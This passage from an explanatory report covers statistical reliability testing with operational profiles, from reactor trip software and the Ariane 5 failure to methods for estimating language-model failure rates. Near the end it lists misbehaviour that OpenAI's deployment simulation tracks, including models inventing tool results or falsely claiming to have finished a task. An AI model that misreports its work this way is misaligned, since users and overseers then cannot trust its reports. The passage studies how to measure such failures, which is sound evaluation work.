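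The public dispute was mostly about whether anyone should rely on such a large program. The Independent reported that the government's advisers on nuclear safety feared undetected design faults and doubted that the secondary system was a sufficient backup. The British Computer Society made similar criticisms in an open letter, in which, according to The Independent, the society called dependence on every item in a 100,000-line program "unsatisfactory" and suggested upgrading the secondary system. In March 1993 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate had replied to the society and did not think its points raised new safety issues (Hansard, 1993).

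The program's length is a weak objection to the figure of one in 1,000, because the number of tests needed for a given bound does not depend on the size of the program. Length is a better reason to worry about rarer failures. A long program has more places for a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 demands, and such a fault has about a 61 percent chance of going undetected in 5,000 tests. The advisers were therefore right to ask how good the backup was.

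Canada's Darlington station had two independent computer systems for shutting down its reactors, and operators claimed a failure rate of about one in 10,000 for each. Welbourne reports that testers there demonstrated about 10,000 successful trips with randomly generated incidents. Even if a single system passed them all, the operators could be only about 63 percent confident in the claimed rate. They could be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below about three in 10,000. They therefore also needed other evidence for the claim, such as analysis of the code.

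The method is still used in Britain. EDF Energy (2024) lists statistical testing as one of two types of black-box testing for building confidence in nuclear equipment. Black-box testing examines a system only through its inputs and outputs.

### When use moves between groups

The cost of a wrong profile is easiest to calculate for the earlier example, in which routine demands fail 0.1 percent of the time and unusual ones 2 percent. Suppose the customers change, and the two groups now each make up half of use:

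| Group | Old share of use | New share of use | New share ÷ old share | Failures per 1,000 demands, old | Failures per 1,000 demands, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Unusual | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 2.9 | 10.5 |

The failure rate rises from 0.29 to 1.05 percent, although the code has not changed. A tester who kept separate results for each group can calculate the new rate without running another test.

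If she knows only the total, she can still limit the damage. Call the old share of group i p(i), its new share p′(i) and its failure rate f(i). The new failure rate is

Σ p′(i) × f(i) = Σ [p′(i) / p(i)] × p(i) × f(i)

Each term on the right is the group's old contribution to the failure rate, multiplied by how much more common the group has become. If r is the largest of these ratios, replacing every ratio with r can only increase the sum. Therefore

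new failure rate ≤ r × old failure rate

Here r is 5, so the new rate is at most 5 × 0.29 = 1.45 percent, which it would reach if all the old failures had come from the unusual group. The smallest ratio, 0.56, similarly gives a lower limit of 0.56 × 0.29, or about 0.16 percent.

The bound assumes that each group's failure rate stays the same, which may not be true if a group contains different kinds of demand. Suppose half of the unusual demands fail 4 percent of the time and the other half never fail. The group's average is still 2 percent. If the new customers' unusual demands are all of the kind that fails, the overall rate becomes 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 2.05 percent, which is above the bound of 1.45 percent. If the two kinds were treated as separate groups, the largest ratio would be 0.5/0.05 = 10, and the correct bound would be 2.9 percent. An attacker who finds one failing demand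 and repeats it changes the profile in the same way, but much more severely.

If a use had zero probability in the old profile, the ratio requires division by zero and the bound gives no protection. If such a use makes up 2 percent of demands and the rest keep their old proportions, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.28 to 2.28 percent. The old tests can't narrow this range, however many there were.

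### When all the tests passed

A tester whose tests all passed doesn't know the old failure rate, only an upper limit on it. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how a change of profile affects this limit. Suppose she ran n(i) tests of kind i and saw no failures. If demands of kind i fail with probability q(i), the chance that every test passes is at most e^(−Σ q(i)n(i)). For 95 percent confidence, she considers all the failure rates that keep this figure at 0.05 or more, which means

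Σ q(i) × n(i) ≤ ln(20) ≈ 3

The failure rates can therefore take any values for which she would have expected no more than about three failures in her tests. In the worst case, all of this allowance belongs to the kind of demand that is most common in real use compared with how often she tested it. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate of

3 × the largest value of p′(i) / n(i)

If the tests match real use, p′(i)/n(i) is 1/N for every kind of demand, where N is the total number of tests, and the limit is the usual 3/N. If they don't match, the limit is multiplied by the same factor as before, the largest ratio of real share to tested share.

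Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 passed tests spread over five kinds of demand. The tester expected the third kind to make up 0.2 percent of use, so she gave it only six tests. If it turns out to make up 10.2 percent, the limit on the failure rate rises from 1.0 to 40 per 1,000 demands. After only six passes, demands of this kind might still fail 39 percent of the time, and 39 percent of 10.2 percent is 4 percent, or 40 per 1,000. The simple formula gives 51 per 1,000 because it overestimates the limit when there are very few tests.

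Relatively few extra tests of rarely tested demands can reduce the problem. If she ran another 300 tests of the third kind, increasing the total by 10 percent, the worst case for any shift of ten percentage points would be about 2.3 per 1,000. If she ran 300 more of every kind, increasing the total by 50 percent, the original limit of 1.0 per 1,000 would hold after any such shift.

The precaution requires even less extra testing if the uncertain demands are all very rare. Bishop and Povyakalo imagine 50 very rare kinds of demand in a test that needs 4,600 passes. Testing each kind five times would add at most 250 tests. The original limit would then hold as long as none of these kinds turned out to make up more than about one in 900 of all demands.

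A tester who doesn't know how often each kind of demand occurs has to test each kind as if it might be the only one. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 tests of each kind without a failure, or 150,000 for 50 kinds. With an accurate profile, she would need about 3,000 in total. If she knows only that no kind exceeds 10 percent of use, she needs about 300 of each, or 15,000 in total, which is 90 percent fewer than if she knew nothing. All these figures assume that she has listed every kind of demand.

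Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, applied the same idea to the code itself. He assumed that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that faulty code causes failures in proportion to how often it runs. In his example, a program always runs one ten-line block, followed by one of two other ten-line blocks. If 99 percent of tests take one branch but users take each branch half the time, the less-tested branch runs 50 times as often in use as in testing, and the average limit on the program's failure rate increases 17-fold.

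If the tests had used both branches equally, the average limit would have stayed the same however users divided their demands, because a rise in one branch would offset a fall in the other. Bishop calls such a test profile "fair". But the limit is averaged over the places where a fault might be, so users who mostly take the faulty branch would still see more failures than the testers did. Bishop also found that loops, shared subroutines and linked decisions make perfectly fair tests unlikely for most real programs. He suggests testing neglected parts of the code separately to make the overall test fairer.

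### How much do errors matter in practice?

These limits describe the worst case, and ordinary errors may do much less harm. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a software system whose faults they knew in advance, so they could compare its actual reliability growth during testing with the predictions of several growth models. When they repeated the comparison with different profiles, errors in the profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of the predictions, though the effect depended on how accurately they had tested the system.

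This was a single case study, but the arithmetic suggests why modest errors in a profile can be harmless. In the two-group example, suppose the tester believes that unusual demands make up 10 percent of use and the true figure is 12 percent. The true failure rate is then 0.328 percent instead of 0.290, a difference of 0.038 percentage points. With 2,000 tests, the standard error is 0.12 points, about three times that difference. With 200,000 tests, the standard error falls to 0.012 points, about a third of the difference.

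The effect of a profile error also depends on how much failure rates differ between groups. If routine and unusual demands both failed 0.3 percent of the time, any mixture of them would fail at that rate, and she would not need a profile. If one group never fails and the other always does, the failure rate equals the second group's share of use, and any error in that share produces an equal error in the estimate. Strigini and Littlewood accordingly say that, in theory, a wrong profile can lead to an estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. They report that some authors expect likely errors to have small effects, but they themselves think testers have too little experience to know in advance which approximations are safe.

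Small errors in the profile matter more when the reliability target is strict. Suppose the profile omits a demand that occurs once in 100,000 demands, and the program always fails on it. This adds 0.00001 to the failure rate. The addition is 1 percent for a program that otherwise fails once in 1,000 demands, but if the program otherwise fails once in a million, the true rate is 11 times the claimed one. An omission that is negligible for a word processor could therefore invalidate a reactor's safety case. Korhonen and colleagues report that Finland's safety requirements called for the reactor trip to fail on fewer than one in 100,000 demands, and a tester would need about 300,000 passes to show this with 95 percent confidence. The tester would also need a profile with no omissions of this size.

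Field data sometimes show a sudden change that a new profile could explain. Bishop describes a commercial telephone switch whose reliability dropped sharply after a tenth of a year of accumulated use. He thinks the move from field trials to full service might have caused the drop, though new faults from programmers' fixes could also explain it.

Strigini and Littlewood know of no definitive way to measure a profile's accuracy, even after release. They recommend recording actual use and comparing it with the test profile, because a large difference at least shows that the reliability figure may be wrong. A developer who has results for each part of the system can often recalculate the figure from the recorded frequencies of use.

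A single profile may also hide differences between customers. In the two-group example, the failure rate is 0.1 percent plus 1.9 percent times the share of unusual demands. Three customers with shares of 5, 10 and 50 percent have failure rates of about 0.20, 0.29 and 1.05 percent. If they use the system equally, the average is 0.51 percent, which correctly predicts the total number of failures but is too high for the first two customers and about half the true rate for the third. Strigini and Littlewood give word processors and spreadsheets as examples of this problem, and warn that the average profile may match no actual user. A buyer who knows her own share of unusual demands can use the formula only if she also knows the failure rate for each group of demands, which sellers seldom publish.

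### The computer as part of the profile

A list of user actions also leaves out much of what affects a program. Jeffrey Voas, a software testing researcher, objected that a program's real profile includes the operating system, the hardware and the stored data as well as user actions. Two customers who perform the same operations equally often can therefore have different failure rates, for example if only one has a nearly full database.

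Including all of this makes the profile much larger. An exchange with 20 operations, four versions of its operating system, three types of hardware and five sizes of database has 20 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,200 combinations. The tester can't safely multiply the separate probabilities to find the probability of each combination, because the conditions may be related. Suppose 10 percent of calls involve the largest databases and 10 percent run on the oldest hardware. If the two were unrelated, 1 percent of calls would involve both, but if the oldest customers have both, 10 percent do. A fault that makes 5 percent of the calls with this combination fail would then cause 0.5 percent of all calls to fail, ten times the 0.05 percent she predicted.

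The objection is to how engineers draw up profiles, and the statistical method can accommodate it. Zhao defines the operational profile to include relevant operating conditions as well as demands. Juhlin's configuration profile at AT&T had already covered how customers set up their systems. The survey *Software testing with an operational profile* (2014) distinguishes kinds of profile partly by the boundary of the software.

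A tester can also avoid working out 1,200 probabilities by picking a customer at random, weighted by how much each uses the system, copying that customer's whole configuration and data, and then drawing a demand. This preserves the relation between large databases and old hardware, and the number of tests she needs does not depend on the number of combinations.

A usage profile can be hard to build in practice, because customers may refuse to share their data and a test laboratory may not have their hardware. No sample of today's customers can include next year's operating system, so the test profile gives it zero probability. A manufacturer that controls the whole machine, as with a reactor protection system, can largely avoid this problem. A company that sells programs for other companies' computers can only state which configurations its reliability claim covers.

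### Ariane 5

The European Space Agency's new rocket, Ariane 5, broke up about 40 seconds after its first launch on June 4, 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement and orientation, ran software that had worked on flights of its predecessor, Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected against overflow because the number could not grow that large on Ariane 4.

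Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 in the first part of its flight. A value related to that speed exceeded the limit the software could handle, and the inertial reference unit shut down. The backup unit had already failed in the same way because it ran the same software. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and steered the rocket sharply off course.

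Ariane 4's flight profile gave these velocities a probability of zero, but they occurred on a normal Ariane 5 flight, so the ratio of new to old frequency in the bound was infinite. The record of successful flights was good evidence about Ariane 4, but a hundred more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault.

Strigini and Littlewood, writing for the agency the following year, cited the failure as a reminder of how important realistic testing is. They also mentioned a timing fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch and had more than a one in 100 chance of occurring on any mission. About 300 random simulated launches would have had a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that common, if the simulation reproduced the conditions that triggered it. For Ariane 5, a single simulated ascent along its planned trajectory, with the real software running in the unit, would have caused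 the overflow.

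## Can a usage profile be written for a general-purpose model?

Engineers could have found the velocities that destroyed Ariane 5 in its flight plan. Nobody has a comparable plan for a general-purpose model, because its users decide what to ask it. A tester who follows Musa's procedure can name the initiators, which are account holders and programs that send requests automatically. The tester must then list the operations each can start, and that list has no obvious end.

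### What the profile would have to list

According to Zhao, a profile for a language model needs frequencies for combinations of the user's purpose, language, and expertise, the earlier conversation, the kinds of document involved, and the material the system retrieves. For an AI agent, which also takes actions, the profile must also cover its tools and permissions, the state of the systems it works on, and the points at which a person intervenes.

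A general-purpose model's failure rate can change with the task, the language, the user's expertise, the length of the conversation, the kind of document and the tools available. A model that explains a two-page English lease well may fail on a 90-page lease in Thai, and a solicitor may reject an explanation that satisfies a tenant. Even a list of 100 tasks, which is short for a general-purpose model, gives 480,000 combinations with 20 languages, 3 levels of expertise, 4 lengths of conversation, 5 kinds of document and 4 sets of tools.

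The tester can sample combinations of language and task instead of running them all, but she has to draw them in the proportions of real use. Separate totals for languages and tasks do not give those proportions.

Published studies of how people use chatbots could supply weights for broad categories of task, but the weight for a category such as "writing" can stay the same while users shift from birthday poems to medical referral letters. Zhao warns that records of use have gaps because some important tasks are rare, privacy limits how closely a profile can follow individual users, and users leave feedback selectively. He suggests combining data on small groups of users with data from similar groups. An assessor who cannot defend a single frequency can use a range and carry it through the calculation.

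### One task, many wordings

Even a narrowly defined task covers many different inputs. Zhao gives the example of a calculator that treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same calculation, which its programmers can guarantee by removing the spaces before the arithmetic begins. A language model computes its reply from the exact text it receives, and no step converts equivalent requests into a common form. Training makes the model likely to reply similarly to similar requests, but one wording can still succeed where another fails.

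Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. This is the largest difference for an old and fairly small model, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect today. The experiment also does not measure how often users would encounter such failures, which depends on the formats they use.

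Zhao's answer is a profile with two levels. The upper level gives the probability P(d) of each task d. The lower level gives the probability K(w | d) that a user who wants task d will express it as input w, which includes the wording, format, language variety and order of the material. If f(w) is the chance that the model fails on input w, then

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(d) × [Σ K(w | d) × f(w)]

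Many language models generate text partly at random and may fail on a prompt in one run and succeed in the next, so f(w) can take any value from 0 to 1.

Suppose people ask a model to total their expenses. Ninety percent of them type the amounts in a sentence, and the model fails on 5 percent of those requests. The rest paste in a table, and the model fails on 50 percent of those. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5 percent. A tester who uses only sentences would report 5 percent. For accountants who paste in a table half the time, the rate would be 27.5 percent.

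An assessor can estimate the lower level by looking at how users edit their requests, collecting different wordings of the same request, or asking people to phrase a task in their own words. Generating paraphrases automatically is easier but does not show how common each one is, and a paraphrase may change the task. If the assessor draws her tests from users' messages, the sample already includes the variation in wording, and she should not add it again. If she knows only that tables make up between 5 and 20 percent of the requests, she can report a failure rate between 7.3 and 14 percent.

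### Earlier work on classifiers

Researchers had already faced a similar problem with neural networks that classify images, since two pictures that look the same to a person may receive different labels. In 2021 Zhao and others published a method for assessing such classifiers that combined an operational profile with tests of small changes to the input. That year Guerriero and others also proposed DeepEST, which samples operational data, concentrating on the inputs a network is likely to get wrong, and then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

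In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (2025), Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues applied DeepEST and six other sampling methods to DistilBERT, a small language model they used to classify texts such as film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 tests from a set of 50,000 reviews, plain random sampling found about 22 failures on average and DeepEST about 76. Random sampling was still among the best methods for estimating accuracy on that set, although the differences were slight.

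This was a much easier problem than a general-purpose model presents. DistilBERT had one task with two possible answers, and the set of reviews served as the profile. The experiment tested how to sample from a known collection of demands, not how to obtain one that represents future use.

### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, proposed a method for models with many tasks. They call it HIP-LLM, and a journal published the paper in 2026. They measure reliability over a stated number of future tasks. The method works as follows:

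1. The assessor divides the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science.
2. She tests the model in each subdomain and counts the successes.
3. She states her prior opinion about each domain, including the average success rate she expects and how closely the subdomains will cluster around it. She can give ranges for these instead of single numbers.
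4. The method combines her opinion with the test results. Results from one subdomain also affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not those in other domains.
5. It averages the subdomains, and then the domains, using their shares of expected use as weights.
6. If the resulting success rate is p, the reliability over n independent tasks is p^n.
7. The method repeats the calculation for many opinions within her ranges and reports the lowest and highest results.

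In simplified form, the prior opinion counts as tests already run, as in the Bayesian estimate for failure-free tests. If the assessor expects a success rate of μ, with the weight of ν tests, and the model passes C of N tests, the estimate is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

If a tester believes that μ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and ν is between 30 and 100, and the model passes 50 of 100 tests, the estimate lies between 0.57 and 0.70. If the model passes 5,000 of 10,000, the estimate lies between 0.501 and 0.504. HIP-LLM also revises μ and ν as results arrive from related subdomains.

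The ranges are useful when there are few tests, because they show how much a conclusion depends on opinion. They do not account for errors in the weights in step 5.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. They used two coding benchmarks and two reading comprehension benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H, which they treated as the reasoning domain. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high school level. They ran each task in a fresh session so that one answer could not affect the next.

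GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2 percent of those in RACE-H. Its estimated reliability therefore changed greatly when they altered the assumed mixture, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90 and 84 percent, changed little. Weighted averages of the scores, without any adjustment for prior opinion, show the size of the effect:

| Share of tasks like RACE-H | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, ten tasks in a row | Sonnet 4.5, next task | Sonnet 4.5, ten tasks in a row |
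|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 25.8% | 89.4% | 32.6% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 4.0% | 86.9% | 24.6% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% | 18.8% |

The two models fail at similar rates when one task in ten resembles RACE-H, but GPT-4o fails almost three times as often as the other model when nine in ten do. A buyer who knows only the benchmark scores cannot tell which mix of tasks is closest to her own.

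None of these mixtures came from measurements of use. The middle row reflects the sizes of the two benchmark data sets, and the researchers chose the others to see how much the estimate would change. They state that they simulated the profiles and that estimating real ones is a separate problem.

The paper's combined results for all four benchmarks also need some caution, because the figure for GPT-4o looks too high. The paper puts the chance of success on the next task at about 0.80 to 0.87 for every model. Applying its weights to its benchmark scores gives about 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for each Claude model, but only 0.68 for GPT-4o.

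In a simulation with a true reliability of 0.586, HIP-LLM and three simpler Bayesian methods all estimated it to within about 1.6 percentage points, using a few hundred tests in most subdomains. With about ten times as many tests, all four had slightly larger errors using the correct profile than using one based on data set sizes. This simulation is weak evidence for the value of an accurate profile, because the wrong one happened to give almost the right average. The GPT-4o example is better evidence, because its groups have very different failure rates.

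Two earlier statistical methods for language models do not specify a usage profile. In a 2024 report for Anthropic, Evan Miller treated benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population and showed how to calculate confidence intervals, including for questions that come in related groups. HiBayES, a 2025 method, uses a hierarchy of domains and subdomains much like HIP-LLM's. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that both methods implicitly assume the benchmark represents actual use.

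For GPT-4o, that assumption could matter far more than sampling error. With 5,000 independent questions in the middle row's mixture, the 95 percent interval would be about 1.2 points either side of 72.4. Using either of the other mixtures changes the estimate by about 14 or 15 points.

### A declared profile for nine chemicals

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied HIP-LLM to a system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, to find out whether three models that vote are more reliable than one. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B each read the same saved web page from the European Chemicals Agency, and the system kept every statement that a majority reported. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the agency's record exactly.

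The researchers divided substances into those with one hazard statement and those with more, and declared that the groups made up 20 and 80 percent of use. They had no usage log to base this on. They did give a formula for estimating a group's share from a log. If m of M logged demands belong to the group, its estimated share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight that the assessor gives to prior opinion. With s = 2 and 20 single-statement substances in a log of 100 demands, the share lies between 19.6 and 21.6 percent. If the log contains only 10 demands, 2 of them in the group, the range is 16.7 to 33.3 percent.

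This range reflects only the choice of prior opinion. The sampling error for 20 demands in 100 is about 8 percentage points either way, so an assessor who relied on the formula alone would be too confident. She would also need to sort logged demands into groups before knowing the answers. Tunctürk and colleagues note that their grouping depends on the agency's record, and that demands in a real log would have to be grouped by a feature of the input instead, such as molecular size.

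Three models each received nine substances ten times. Of the 270 calls, three were excluded because of server errors. No model failed on a substance with one hazard statement. On the others, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. For the declared profile, the estimated failure rate was 3.6 to 6.2 percent of demands for the voting system, compared with 0.05 to 3.6 percent for GPT-5-mini alone. Voting protected the system against the weakest model's failures but did not clearly improve on the best model.

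The researchers warned that ten runs on one substance are not ten independent demands. Gemini's seven failures, for example, all came from a single substance. The researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they counted each substance only once, the range for the voting system widened to 4.8–40.7 percent, and they could no longer distinguish it from GPT-5-mini.

An error in the declared profile mattered less. Letting the share of single-statement substances vary from 5 to 35 percent widened the range for the voting system from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Testing more substances would therefore have helped more than collecting better usage data. This may not hold for a general-purpose model, whose tasks differ far more than two groups of chemicals do.

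### Deciding what counts as a failure

The chemical study used the European agency's record as its oracle, but many requests to a general-purpose model have no such record. Zhao also points out that an awkward phrase, an unresolved request and seriously wrong advice should not count equally. An assessor can use severity classes, as Musa did, or replace the 0 or 1 in the failure calculation with a score.

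She must also decide how to count a refusal to answer. Zhao cites a study of several language model families by Zhou and colleagues. Models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that seemed plausible. Human participants overlooked some of the errors. Whether the adapted models are more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

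Grading thousands of replies usually requires another model, and model graders have their own biases. They may prefer longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers that resemble their own. Zhao suggests that experts check a sample of the grader's verdicts, with every important group of demands represented, so that the assessor can correct for the errors. If the grader detects a known share of real failures and wrongly flags a known share of good replies, then

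true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the grader flags 6 percent of English replies, catches 80 percent of real failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good replies. The true failure rate is (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1 percent. If the grader catches only half of the failures in another language, the same 6 percent implies a true rate of 8.3 percent. An assessor who applies the English correction to both languages would miss this difference. Adding graders may not help, because graders that agree may share the same bias.

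### Memory within a conversation

Many people ask a series of questions in one conversation, where an early mistake can affect later answers. The HIP-LLM experiments did not include such conversations. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, extended HIP-LLM to them with a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain like the Cleanroom usage model, except that nobody can observe its states directly. Each state has its own success rate, and the conversation may change state after each task.

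If θ(s) is the success rate in state s and A(s, t) is the probability of moving from state s to state t, the chance that the next n tasks all succeed is

R(s, n) = θ(s) × Σ A(s, t) × R(t, n − 1)

where the sum runs over all states t, and R(s, 1) = θ(s).

For example, suppose a conversation can be clear or confused. The model succeeds on 98 percent of tasks when the conversation is clear and 60 percent when it is confused. After each task, a clear conversation becomes confused with probability 0.05, and a confused one becomes clear with probability 0.2. In the long run, conversations are clear 80 percent of the time, so the average success rate is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 90.4 percent.

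If the tasks were independent, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.904^10, or 36 percent. The formula gives 60 percent for a conversation that is clear now, 16 percent for one that is confused, and 51 percent as the long-run average. Failures cluster, so long runs without one are more common than they would be with independent tasks. As with other dependent tests, the results are also less informative. In long sessions of this kind, 2,000 results give only about as much information as 770 independent ones.

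The researchers tested the idea by running the four HIP-LLM benchmarks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, keeping each domain's tasks in one continuous conversation. They fitted the model to the first 70 percent of each session and used it to predict the rest. Allowing several states improved the predictions for Claude on reasoning and for GPT-5.2 on coding. They concluded that ignoring this dependence may make reliability estimates overconfident.

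A session of hundreds of benchmark questions is not much like an ordinary conversation, as they acknowledge. They also assumed that the next kind of task does not depend on the state of the conversation. In practice, a user who gets a wrong answer may rephrase the question, ask for a correction or give up, so a failure can affect which task comes next. A Cleanroom usage model could represent this by splitting its states.

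### Changes that end a claim

For a service built on a language model, the version that a reliability claim covers includes more than the model. Zhao lists the operator's instructions to the model, the settings for generating text, the sources it retrieves, the filters, and the rules that decide which model handles a request. He cites Chen and colleagues, who found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. A customer may not know that a provider has changed something.

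Users and graders can change too. If the failure rate rises after a company replaces its grading model, the new grader may be detecting failures the old one missed. Zhao therefore recommends recording the versions of the service, the profile and the grading procedure separately, together with a review date and the changes that would require new tests. Between full rounds of testing, a company could monitor a small sample of conversations. Tunctürk and colleagues did not pin GPT-5-mini and Gemini to dated versions, so someone who repeats their study may be testing different models under the same names.

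### A billing service

Some of these problems become manageable when a company restricts what the model does. Zhao imagines a customer-support service that reads the company's policy documents and a limited summary of the customer's account. It answers billing questions and can recommend passing a case to staff, but it cannot change an account.

Each demand is a conversation about one billing dispute. It ends when the customer gets an answer or gives up, the service passes on the case, or the conversation reaches a set limit. Serious failures include giving materially wrong billing advice, revealing private account information, and falsely claiming to have resolved a dispute. Staff can check for most of these failures using the account and the policy documents. The company can clear the conversation history between disputes.

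The company's records of past disputes could supply a first profile. Suppose they show three kinds of dispute, and tests give the following rates of serious failure:

| Kind of dispute | Share of disputes (%) | Serious failures (%) | Contribution to the total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Missing refund | 30 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Cancelled contract | 20 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
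| Total | 100 | | 1.8 |

Zhao uses the same total, 1.8 percent, as a hypothetical estimate. In his example, the company will accept the service only if it can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 2.5 percent. The upper confidence bound is 2.9 percent, so the company does not accept the service. The true rate may well be below the limit, but the company does not yet have enough evidence to be 95 percent confident of that.

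Twelve serious failures in about 670 independent conversations would produce these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,450 conversations, including 26 failures, to bring the upper bound just below 2.5 percent. It would need more if many of the disputes arose from the same incident, such as a faulty batch of bills.

The company can also reweight these results when the mix of disputes changes. If a price rise doubles the share of disputes about cancelled contracts to 40 percent, and the other kinds keep their relative proportions, the estimated failure rate rises to 2.2 percent. The company could not do this for a general-purpose assistant if users started bringing it a kind of task that nobody had listed.

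Customers can still type anything into a billing service, and attackers, whom Zhao excludes from the profile, will look for wordings that make it fail. The company would also have to allow for differences in wording and errors in grading, either of which could move the upper bound by more than the 0.4 percentage points between it and the limit. Zhao has not tried the complete procedure on a real service, and he says researchers still have to check whether profiles built this way predict the failures customers later experience.

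## Can replayed user conversations replace a written profile?

In the billing example, the company's staff would sort past disputes into kinds and count each kind. A developer with many recorded conversations can skip the sorting and use the conversations themselves as tests. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explained it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series of models.

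OpenAI published a precursor on its alignment blog in December 2025. It piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and described the pilot in that model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

### From recorded conversation to forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Testers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it. What remains is a conversation prefix.
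2. The unreleased model answers each prefix, in an environment as close to the live product as the testers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The testers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the grading model. The share of answers that the grader flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
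5. After the release, the testers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Most of these steps correspond to something Musa or the Cleanroom engineers did:

| Deployment simulation | Operational testing |
|---|---|
| Draw prefixes at random from recent traffic | Draw demands at random from the operational profile |
| Answer them with the unreleased model | Run the program on each demand |
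| Freeze the graders | Fix the specification that serves as the oracle |
| Count the share of answers flagged | Estimate the probability of failure on demand |
| Grade real traffic after release | Compare the estimate with failures in the field |

The audit has no close counterpart in the testing of telephone exchanges. Those testers knew beforehand, from a specification, what would count as a failure, but nobody can be sure that a list of a general-purpose model's failures is complete.

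A demand here is a conversation prefix, meaning one user message and everything that came before it. If testers sample N prefixes from user traffic and the grader flags K answers, K/N estimates the probability of failure on demand, and nobody needs to know how likely any single prefix was. Musa needed a written profile to sample from, but here testers can sample the traffic directly. If one message in 5,000 is in Thai, about 40 of 200,000 sampled prefixes will be in Thai, with the mix of tasks, wordings and conversation lengths that Thai speakers bring. Testers therefore don't need to list 480,000 combinations and estimate the frequency of each.

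Replaying conversations is convenient, but when use changes, testers can't reweight their results for the new mixture of demands until they have sorted the prefixes into groups.

### What counted as misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as harassment, sexual content, or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background.

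These categories cover only part of what Musa would have called failure. "Fabricated facts", for example, counts an answer only if the model's own reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. If a model gives a wrong tax deadline and its reasoning doesn't indicate the error, it has failed its user, but no category counts the mistake. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method could in principle measure any property of a model's answers. To count mistakes like the wrong deadline, testers would need a grader with access to the right answer.

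The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which assessed only the last answer in each conversation. Because the testers used the same grader before and after release, an error that affects both measurements equally doesn't show up when they are compared. If the grader misses half of all harassment, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. The comparison therefore shows how well the method predicts the grader's verdicts, and the testers have to check separately whether those verdicts are correct.

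### Whose conversations the sample contained

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, with identifying information removed:

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | about 200,000 |
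| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | about 700,000 |

All came from the Thinking versions of these models, which reason at length before they answer, and from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out the following:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies' programs use the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
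- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process
- temporary chats
- OpenAI's own employees

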